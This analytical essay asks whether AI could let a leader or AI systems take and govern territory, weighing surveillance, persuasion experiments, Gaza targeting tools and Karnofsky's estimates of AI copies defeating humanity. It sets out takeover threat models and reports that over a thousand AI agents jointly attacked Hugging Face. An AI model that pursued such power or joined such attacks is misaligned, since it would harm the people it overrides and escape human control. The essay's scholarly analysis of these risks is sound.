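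Reading private messages in bulk can correct outsiders' assumptions. Censors in Vichy France opened 4,352 letters from the Montpellier region in December 1943 that mentioned acts the regime classed as terrorism. Of these, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and only 142 sympathetic, which contradicted observers' beliefs about popular opinion. But anyone who suspected a censor would read their letter had a reason to condemn the resistance. An AI could read every message in a country instead of a few thousand, and people who knew this would write more carefully.

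AI can also combine many kinds of data about the same person or place, a technique engineers call sensor fusion. A phone's location may mean little until an analyst matches it with a payment and a face in camera footage.

Conversation at scale could matter most, because it might get around the villager's fear of being seen to inform. An AI could talk privately to every adult in a province, in dialect, for as long as each one liked. Kalyvas cites a raid north of Baghdad in which a woman whispered to Iraqi soldiers that her neighbour had grenades. The soldiers found nothing, then searched her house too, for show, so that the neighbour would not suspect her. A phone conversation needs no such cover, unless insurgents inspect phones.

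If accusers risked less, they would probably make more false denunciations. Kalyvas thinks the best remedy is to cross-check accusations and punish liars, but that civil war armies rarely manage this because it takes an efficient bureaucracy and a high level of control. AI could supply the bureaucracy by comparing each accusation with land disputes, old debts and a hundred other conversations, but someone would still have to enter the village and protect the witnesses.

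### Finding a few fighters among many people

Suppose that 10,000 of a territory's 1,000,000 people are fighters, and that an AI classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It flags 9,000 fighters and 49,500 other people, so only about 15% of its flags are right. In general, if a share p of the population are fighters, and the classifier flags a share t of fighters and a share f of everyone else, the share of correct flags is

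pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

When p is small, f matters enormously.

| Classifier | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 5% of others | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% of others | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| Requires two unrelated signals, each like the first row | 8,100 | 2,475 | 77% |

The last row shows the value of sensor fusion. If phone records and drone video each catch 90% of fighters and wrongly flag 5% of everyone else, and their errors are unrelated, an analyst who flags only people picked out by both will be right about three times in four. But errors are often related. A fighter's brother who lives in his house and borrows his phone looks suspicious in both kinds of data, so the second source adds little.

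Better AI can reduce errors only as far as the data allow. Suppose that 9,900 non-fighters, such as medics, shopkeepers and cousins, have records indistinguishable from those of the fighters. Any classifier that flags 90% of the fighters then also flags about 90% of these people, and about half its flags are wrong. A superintelligence would do no better without new information, perhaps from a neighbour.

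The classifier can be useful for coercion even if most of the people it flags are innocent. In the table's first row, a fighter has a 90% chance of being flagged and anyone else has a 5% chance, so staying out of the fight cuts the risk by a factor of 18. This may help explain a puzzle in Kalyvas's evidence. Most of the people whom the IRA shot as informers in Ireland around 1920 had never informed, yet British intelligence judged the IRA's campaign against informers highly effective. Kalyvas argues that such killing deters if people believe the killers choose their victims with reasonable accuracy. If the killers instead kill everyone nearby, obedience protects people little better than defiance, so they turn to any rival who can protect them.

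### Missing, false and untested knowledge

Some things go unrecorded, such as a conversation in a field, a grudge or a tunnel dug by hand. People can hide such things on purpose, as soldiers hide from drones, but hiding also leaves traces. Osama bin Laden's house in Abbottabad had no phone or internet connection, and his household burned its rubbish. These precautions helped to conceal him for years, but they were odd for such a large house, and that became one of the clues that led to his discovery. A superintelligence would be much better at noticing such oddities, so leaving no record protects a secret less than it seems to.

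False evidence is harder to handle when a whole population has reason to produce it. In the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, a farmer might attend a Communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The Communists reported that 90% of the villagers supported them, while the village chief reported that more than 95% had voted, almost all for anti-Communists. An AI with both reports would notice the contradiction at once, but there might be no hidden loyalty for it to find. The farmer may have mainly wanted to survive and planned to side with whoever won.

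Some facts don't exist until someone acts. Villagers may not know how they will respond to a curfew or a new governor, so nobody can find the answer in their messages. A leader can learn by trying the policy in ten villages before extending it to a thousand, and AI would make such trials quicker to run and interpret. But opponents would see the trials too. They could stay quiet in the ten villages and resist elsewhere, or attack those ten so that the policy seems to fail.

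### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of an army using AI to search a hostile population, and Israel had advantages that a distant leader might lack. In the 2026 interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, computer scientist Rainer Rehak lists satellite and drone images, camera footage, phone locations, payments and family ties among the data Israel could use.

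Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the military's digital tools. One used phone locations to track the evacuation of northern Gaza. The Gospel proposed buildings to attack. Lavender scored residents on suspected membership of an armed group, and officers reportedly set the score above which a person could become a target. Where's Daddy? alerted operators when a marked person entered a particular place, often the family home. According to Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, the army had gone from 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day by the war of May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that these figures measure how fast the military produced targets, not how many it attacked.

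The most serious claims come from *Lavender*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham (2024) for the magazine *+972*, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the war's early weeks. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Two officers said early rules allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior operative.

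The IDF, Israel's military, told the *Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must verify every target independently and assess the expected civilian harm. Human Rights Watch found a February 2023 presentation that is hard to reconcile with this denial. In it, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

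Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes the two sides' accounts as partly consistent. Both say that software gathers the intelligence and a person approves the target, but they disagree about how much checking that person does. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024), from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the tools had improved speed more than accuracy, but that nobody could fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

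The 10% figure is uncertain because it comes from an internal check that no outsider has audited. If it is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly. In a population of roughly 2.2 million, Lavender would have wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of people who were not militants, close to the rate of the better classifier in the table. That is surprisingly low, and the 10% figure may depend on counting people with loose ties to Hamas as correctly marked. It also doesn't measure how many militants the system missed.

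The threshold also matters, because an average error rate doesn't show how accurate the additional names are when officers loosen the threshold to get more. Suppose they loosen the table's second classifier so that it catches 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. They gain 500 fighters and 8,910 other people, so only about one in twenty of the new names is a fighter.

The data probably got worse as the war went on. The head of Unit 8200 had written that repeatedly changing phones or addresses could count as suspicious, and the war forced huge numbers of civilians to do both. Power cuts and damaged networks made phone locations less reliable, and Human Rights Watch found that military data posted online by mistake contained population figures matching a ten-year-old census. Errors may also have gone uncorrected. TRT Haber (2026), a Turkish state broadcaster hostile to Israel,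 relays a *+972* report that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone killed after being flagged.

Amy Neustein defends the tools in an opinion piece summarized by Lebanon24 (2026). She argues that checking everything by hand might have pushed the army towards less precise methods, because Israel was short of time, with more than 240 hostages in Gaza and allies pressing it to finish quickly. Kalyvas gives the general idea some support in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, where he argues that armies kill indiscriminately because it takes far fewer resources than selecting their victims. AI should reduce the resources that selection takes. But an army can use what it saves for more strikes instead of better ones, and if the reported rules on civilian deaths are accurate, Israel did a good deal of this.

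### Targets and political aims

By the 35th day of the war in Gaza, Israel said it had struck 15,000 targets, twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014, according to TRT Haber. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted more than 72,000 dead by February 2026. Israel's intelligence clearly helped it kill most of Hamas's senior leaders in Gaza. Yet when a ceasefire began in October 2025, after two years of war, Hamas still had armed men and soon resumed policing the areas that Israeli troops had left.

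The search for the hostages was a purer test of local knowledge. Israel badly wanted to find them, in a territory about 40 kilometres long that it had watched for years. Its forces rescued eight alive, and most of the other survivors came home through negotiated exchanges. Captors can hold a hostage underground and off every network, and can kill him if rescuers come close, so even a correct location may be useless.

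According to Israeli intelligence sources cited by Human Rights Watch, the Gospel also selected "power targets", civilian buildings that the army bombed to shock residents into pressuring Hamas. Some Gazans protested against Hamas in March 2025 but did not dislodge it. The AI could pick the buildings, but its target lists could not show how frightened people would treat an armed group that could punish them, so the expected effect was a guess.

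None of this sets an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do. Lavender was a statistical classifier used by a hurried army, and a far better system might have found the hostages or predicted that strikes on power targets would fail. But Israel would still have needed someone to govern Gaza in Hamas's place, and identifying a workable government is different from getting Gazans to accept it.

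## Persuasion and legitimacy

A government that people accept needs fewer soldiers than one they reject, so a leader who hopes to rule for long has good reason to win people over. Poor persuasive ability is one of the four shortages in the optimists' argument, and in recent experiments AI has out-argued some of the best human persuaders. How much this skill would help a leader depends on how long people stay persuaded and how much they will do as a result.

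### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with an AI or a human persuader. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person. The persuading AIs, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted opinion by about 13 points compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. No group of human persuaders shifted it as much.

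| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later gave 43 of them a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved only slightly, and the improvement may have been due to chance.

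The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under these limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. Volume would probably help less in a meeting, where nobody can take in 294 words at once.

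Greater intelligence might still supply better arguments as well as more of them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined 76,977 responses to 19 models on 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion. If that trend continued, ten more points would take about two million times as much computing. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently, so developers can make a model more persuasive with less computing. The methods that worked best also made the models' claims less accurate.

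Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results count against the idea that an AI could persuade anyone by finding that person's weak spot. But the models in *Levers* knew only a participant's opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some tests, nine facts such as age and party. A leader who had read someone's messages for ten years would know much more about them.

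### How long people stay persuaded

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points.

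Other studies that followed up sooner also found that much of the effect faded. In *Levers*, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for lower college fees. Its effect on a five-point scale fell from 0.36 to 0.21 in five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case did about as well as the chatbot, both at first and after five weeks.

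Voters also moved less on candidates than participants did on policies. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with over 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Six minutes with a chatbot moved Harris voters almost four points towards Trump, and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. A month later, these shifts had shrunk but not vanished.

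*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was at least as strong two weeks later as on the first day. The experiment had only about fifty participants, so it is weak evidence against the larger studies that found decay. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after five minutes with a chatbot explaining Republican views, but that most of the warmth had gone within a week.

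A leader could repeat the conversation. If each one moved a person ten points, 40% of the effect survived a month, and the effects added up, monthly conversations would eventually hold that person's opinion between about 7 and 17 points above where it began. Nobody knows whether effects add up like this; Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future research. People might also tire of hearing the same case.

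Reaching people is also a problem. Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to talk, and most voters won't spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, against $100 by ordinary campaigning, but that campaigns could expand their ordinary methods much more easily. The leader might get around this by controlling the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already consult every week, and deciding which positions they argue for. A small bias in every answer would reach people who never agreed to a political conversation. But researchers and rivals could detect the bias by asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

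### From opinions to obedience

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

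The same research group tested political action in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the AIs and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Packing a conversation with facts worked best for changing opinions and worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already had.

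Getting a sympathizer to sign a petition, which takes a minute, is much easier than ruling someone who wants the ruler gone. A conscript or a farmer losing his land has to keep obeying for years, despite real hardship, while friends and relatives urge him not to. No experiment has tested anything like that, and since the shifts in opinion did not predict even the signatures, they are a poor guide to obedience. The petition result could still matter a great deal to a leader who already has a sympathetic minority, because a few thousand people willing to march, inform or take jobs in a new administration can be more useful than a small shift in everyone's opinion.

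### The most a perfect persuader can achieve

No experiment has included a superintelligent persuader. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow calculated how well a perfect persuader could do against a listener who reasons correctly. In their example, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and will convict if the chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He can choose any investigation but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

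A thorough investigation would lead the judge to convict only the 30 guilty defendants out of 100. The prosecutor can win 60 cases with a sloppy investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half the people it implicates are guilty, which is enough for him to convict. If it implicated any more innocent people, fewer than half of those implicated would be guilty, and the judge would stop convicting anyone.

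The limit holds for any method of persuasion. A listener who reasons correctly can't expect to be talked into a higher belief on average, because he would already hold that belief. So if he starts with belief p, acts only when his belief reaches t, and acts a share a of the time, then a × t can't exceed p, which gives

a ≤ p / t

If the prior probability of guilt (p) is 30% and the judge convicts when that probability reaches 50% (t), the prosecutor can win a conviction at most 60% of the time. Being free to lie would not raise this limit, because the judge would take possible lies into account.

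Suppose a villager thinks there is a 5% chance that an occupying leader will keep a promise of amnesty, and would hand over his rifle if he thought the chance was 50%. The leader can get the rifle at most 10% of the time. If the villager needs to be 90% sure, because a mistake would get him killed, the maximum falls to about 6%. Greater intelligence doesn't raise these limits. However, they are averages over cases where the claim is true and cases where it is false. The prosecutor convicted every guilty defendant and only 43% of the innocent ones, so the limit mainly restricts a persuader whose claim is false. A leader who really will keep the promise may be able to prove it. The leader can also lower the confidence the villager needs by paying for the rifle or protecting him, although that is more bargaining than persuasion.

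### Careless listeners and chosen ones

Real people don't reason like the judge. In the debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between how many false claims people heard and whether they thought the persuader had lied. False claims also persuaded about as well as true ones. If a judge took every result at face value, a prosecutor could rig the investigation to find everyone guilty and win every case, so the limit does not protect credulous people.

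But people can also fall short of ideal reasoning by being too stubborn. Many ignore even good arguments from outside their family, party or religion. They are harder to persuade than Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who follows the evidence. Whether real people are easier or harder to persuade than ideal reasoners probably depends on the subject. The debating experiments used policy questions on which most people have little at stake.

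A persuader can also choose whom to approach. A leader who needs one guard to open a door can talk to 20. If each has a 10% chance of agreeing and they decide independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. On average, though, 18 will refuse, and any of them may report the approach. An AI that could tell in advance which guard was in debt or angry with his commander would need to ask fewer people. Choosing whom to approach helps with a theft or a coup, where a few people are enough, but much less with governing a country, which needs the cooperation of millions, including people who are hard to persuade.

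### Why consent is cheaper than force

Persuading people of one policy at a time is also a poor substitute for legitimacy, an accepted right to be obeyed. Someone who hates a tax may still pay it because he accepts parliament's right to impose it. A ruler without legitimacy has to persuade people of each policy, pay them to comply or frighten them.

A ruler who relies on fear alone needs a lot of enforcement. Suppose ten million taxpayers could each save $1,000 by cheating and would pay a $5,000 fine if caught. Fear alone will keep them honest only if the ruler catches at least one cheat in five, which means auditing about two million people a year for this one tax. If 95% would pay anyway because they think they should, the ruler could audit nobody and lose only 5% of the revenue, at least until people learned that there were no audits. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist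 Tom Tyler reported from interviews with Chicago residents that belief in the authorities' right to be obeyed was a better predictor of whether people obeyed the law than fear of being caught. He relied on what people said about their own behaviour, so the comparison is rough.

AI could make audits much cheaper, but people still contribute less out of fear than by consent. Fear can stop Hayek's shipper from smuggling, but it is unlikely to make him volunteer what he knows. As long as the enforcers are people, someone also has to win them over. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards by their opinions.

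A leader with superintelligence could try to earn legitimacy by governing well. Cures for common diseases and rapid growth would probably win over many people whom no argument could move. This seems to be the most promising route to consent, and it requires an AI that can do more than persuade. But people often care who governs them as well as how well they are governed. Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippines towards independence from the United States, said he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. Many colonies likewise put self-rule ahead of the quality of government.

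### Authority, trust and collective power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes legitimacy central to power in general. When asked to define intelligence, he called it the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. His questioner replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concluded that he had defined intelligence as power. If a writer defines superintelligence this way, the claim that a superintelligence would get what it wants is true by definition, like the claim that a leader with a decisive strategic advantage would win.

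If intelligence instead means skill at abstract problems, it is only loosely connected to power over people, which is why physicists don't run the world. In Patel's view, Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Power comes mostly from "having the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate with you". Intelligence matters more to the power of groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the usual ways, and doubts that a single AI would take over by outthinking everyone.

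A reader replied under Patel's essay that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and the copies can share memories. A lone human on the savannah is weak compared with a large group, and AIs can communicate with each other far more easily than with people. On the EA Forum, where the essay was also posted, another reader imagined thousands of nearly identical copies, each with a physicist's understanding and a politician's social sense. If the copies shared the same goals, they would not need to build trust as people do.

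The reply works well against the comparison with lone geniuses. Copies could supply the engineers, planners and clerks that Trevithick lacked, though his country had them. But they can't supply other people's consent. Even if ten thousand copies of an AI cooperate perfectly, a villager may think they have no more right to be obeyed than one copy. So the reply is strongest for aims that need little human cooperation, such as building weapons or running factories, and weakest for governing people who have not agreed to be governed.

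There is a little evidence on whether people would willingly give an AI authority. *Synthetic political actors*, a study of candidates and parties built around AI, lists several that did very badly. AI Steve, a chatbot-centred campaign for the British parliament in 2024, won 179 votes and came last of eight. A candidate for mayor of Tama in Japan who promised government by AI won 516 votes and came last of three. Fringe candidates usually lose, so these results are weak evidence about attitudes to AI. The Japanese engineer Takahiro Anno, who used an AI version of himself to answer voters' questions, came fifth of 56 candidates for governor of Tokyo in 2024. The party he then founded, Team Mirai, won 3.8 million votes and 11 seats in Japan's lower house in 2026. Those voters elected people who use AI, so the result doesn't show that they would accept an AI's authority.

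### Water for a city

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, recounts a presentation where an engineer from a leading AI firm suggested that AGI could bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama answers that engineers already know what a good water system looks like. Cities lack one because residents don't want to pay more, water workers fear that automation will take their jobs, shopkeepers don't want their streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many places, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at very high prices. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

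That claim is too strong, because several of these people want things that a good planner could provide. The AI might find a cheaper design, work out how to pay the water workers for the jobs they would lose, and dig up the streets one by one when business is slow. Cities have also solved the problem with ordinary intelligence. Ek Sonn Chan, who took over Phnom Penh's water authority in 1993, cut the share of its water lost to leaks and theft from about 72% to about 6%. When he tried to make a general pay for his water, the general put a gun to his head. Ek Sonn Chan came back with armed men and cut off the general's water.

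Competence alone would not have been enough. He could send armed men to a general's house because the government backed him, and he gradually won residents' trust by providing water worth paying for. An AI could advise a thousand water managers as good as he was, which might be an enormous benefit. But each manager would need a government willing to support them against the generals and gangs, and governments often profit from those people. The leader would first have to persuade or replace those governments.

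### Messages from a known enemy

The target may also realize who is trying to persuade it. Weisiger argues that even perfect wording would not convince officials, soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. He adds that if people came to believe that messages favouring the enemy were AGI propaganda, nationalist resistance would probably harden. An army that had conquered territory with AGI would then find that territory harder to govern. A local mayor who sincerely thought surrender was wise would also sound like the enemy's AI, so the leader might lose the advocates who could have helped most.

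Weisiger gives no data for this prediction, and experiments on labelling AI messages give it mixed support. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by almost ten points on average, and the label made no significant difference. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites another study in which an AI label weakened the effect.

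Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. When the campaign used a chatbot instead of a human, people found it less acceptable, by more than half a point on a seven-point scale, and thought worse of the organization behind it. But they were just as willing to take part in the conversation. So people can disapprove of AI persuasion and still be open to it, which is more favorable to the leader than Weisiger's argument suggests.

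Neither experiment tested an AI that belonged to an enemy. People who accept facts about college athletes from an AI may still reject what it tells them about a ceasefire if it belongs to an army that is bombing them. Nationalist hostility to a foreign army would probably matter more than dislike of chatbots, so these experiments may understate the backlash in a war.

### Acting through trusted officials

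The leader could avoid the backlash by staying out of sight. If an AI influenced a few hundred of the judges, generals, priests and presenters whom people already trust, they could give the orders instead. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, an advantage their experiments with strangers did not test. This approach also makes seizing control of one's own state look easier than ruling a foreign one, because the officials already answer to the leader.

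Germany ruled much of France this way from 1940. Marshal Philippe Pétain was a hero of the First World War, and many French people trusted him when he agreed to an armistice and took over the government at Vichy. His officials kept order and ran the economy, and French police rounded up Jews for deportation, so Germany needed relatively few of its own police. Pétain's reputation helped Germany far more than its own propaganda could have.

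But people had trusted Pétain to protect them. As his government gave Germany more of what it wanted, he lost much of their support. In February 1943 his government began drafting young men to work in Germany, and tens of thousands went into hiding, many of them to join the resistance. A superintelligent adviser might have foreseen this and asked for less. It might also have kept the arrangement secret, although with hundreds of officials involved, one would probably have revealed it.

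## Manpower: copies, robots and the policing of populations

Germany ruled France through local officials. A leader who can't find such officials has to supply its own clerks and guards, and strong powers have often had too few of both. The optimists expect AI to end this shortage, since software can copy itself. Copies could replace missing clerks fairly easily, but replacing guards would also require manufacturing robot bodies.

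### Karnofsky's count of copies

Holden Karnofsky made an influential version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. Other writers had argued that a superintelligence would win by outwitting everyone or inventing new weapons. Karnofsky argued that AIs no cleverer than people could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone through sheer numbers if they coordinated against humanity.

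He took his figures from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need. The argument goes like this:

1. Around 2036, someone builds an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do.
2. Training it takes about 10³⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation).
3. Running one copy takes only about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
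4. Once training ends, the developer can use the same computing power to run copies.

Dividing the second figure by the third gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years, so the developer could run some 300 million copies for a year each. The world has about 5 billion people of working age, and Karnofsky estimates that the copies would equal 5–10% of them. The copies would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. Copies don't sleep, so a year of continuous running equals about four human working years.

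He treats this as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing, so their population might soon reach billions.

### The estimate with newer figures

Two of Karnofsky's assumptions look doubtful in 2026. One is the size of the training run. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's look back at Cotra's report, argues that her premises were impressively correct but her forecast was about twenty years too late. If human-level AI arrives early, it will probably come from a smaller training run than Karnofsky assumed, and its developer will have fewer computers to run it on. If 10²⁸ FLOP were enough to train it, the same division would give 3 million copies.

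The other is the amount of computing each copy needs. Developers now improve their models partly by letting them reason at length before they answer, which takes more computing per answer. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, a developer could run only a hundredth as many. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* lists fewer simultaneous copies among the likely consequences of this shift. For similar reasons, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the first human-level models would have less impact.

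Newer estimates start from the computers that developers already use to run models. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, puts OpenAI's capacity at about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At Karnofsky's figure of about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day per copy, OpenAI could have run about 1.2 million copies.

Epoch AI preferred to count tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. OpenAI's computers could produce about 19 trillion a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But on software tasks, models use between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a person's daily work, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about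 300 million.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They divided 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000, the average number that models use in attempts of up to eight hours at AI research tasks, and got 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A blog post, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), compared the AI industry's revenue with the cost of an AI that does one employee's work, and estimated 6.8 million digital employees worldwide.

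| Method | Whose computers | Workers | Share of 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computers reused (2022) | One future developer | 300 million | 6% |
| Same running cost, actual computing (2025) | OpenAI | 1.2 million | 0.02% |
| Tokens (2025) | OpenAI | 7 million | 0.1% |
| Tokens (2026) | One developer | 20 million | 0.4% |
| Revenue (2026) | Whole world | 6.8 million | 0.1% |

The worldwide estimate in the last row is lower than the estimate for a single developer in the row above it, which gives some idea of how rough these numbers are. None of them is an estimate of how many people AI could replace today, because Epoch AI counted only tasks that AI can already do, and Chan and colleagues assumed expert-level AI that costs no more to run than current models.

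Even so, a developer that reached human-level AI tomorrow would probably have far fewer copies than Karnofsky expected, though it might not have to wait long for the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of AIs a developer can run grows about 25-fold a year if their ability stays the same, because models become roughly ten times cheaper to run and computing capacity grows about 2.5 times. At that rate, 20 million AI workers would become 500 million in a year. The number grows more slowly when developers use part of these gains to build more capable models, as they usually do. Faster copies can also make up for smaller numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computers.

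### Agents at work today

The largest publicly described AI workforces are much smaller. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. That figure covers one platform at one company and doesn't show how many agents the company could run. AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's own rating, but did not work fully autonomously in any area it measured.

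Large groups of agents can also act together without being told to, as more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. But adding agents doesn't guarantee more useful work. Chan and colleagues note that extra researchers may duplicate each other's efforts or have to wait for steps that can only happen in sequence.

### Desk work and street work

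Suppose a leader wants to govern a hostile country of 40 million people and has 20 million human-level AI workers, one for every two inhabitants. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, kept an unusually close watch on its population with about one full-time employee for every 180 people. The AI workers could read every message, talk to residents by phone, keep the tax records and plan the patrols, but they could not search a cellar or hold a prisoner.

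Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs lack bodies by imagining skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as we are, who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet. People would be right to worry about them. AIs could likewise recruit human allies, operate robots remotely and make money to pay for both.

The comparison is persuasive as an argument about defeat, which is how he uses it. People on another planet might well wreck our economy, disable our weapons or talk one country into attacking another. Collecting taxes in our villages would be much harder for them. They could hire people here to do it, and the pay would be no great obstacle, since 800,000 guards at $30,000 each would cost $24 billion a year. But hired guards can quit, sell information or change sides, so the leader would again depend on the loyalty of a large number of people.

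### Guards for 40 million people

The figure of 800,000 is based on a rule of thumb from James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation. He proposed in 1995 that stabilizing a troubled country takes about 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, counting local police as well as foreign soldiers. For 40 million people that makes 800,000, far more than the active-duty US Army. If each unit spends a third of its time in the country and the rest recovering and training, the leader needs 2.4 million. Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003, so under the rule it needed 500,000 security personnel, but the occupying powers had fewer than 200,000 troops there.

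The rule rests on a few cases, chiefly British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland, and it ignores how good the troops are and how much they know. Better information should reduce the number needed. If patrols find the enemy as rarely as they did in Vietnam, an AI that made each patrol ten times as likely to succeed would let a tenth as many do the same hunting. But many of the 800,000 are there to protect people, including the villagers who inform, and protection requires a continuous presence.

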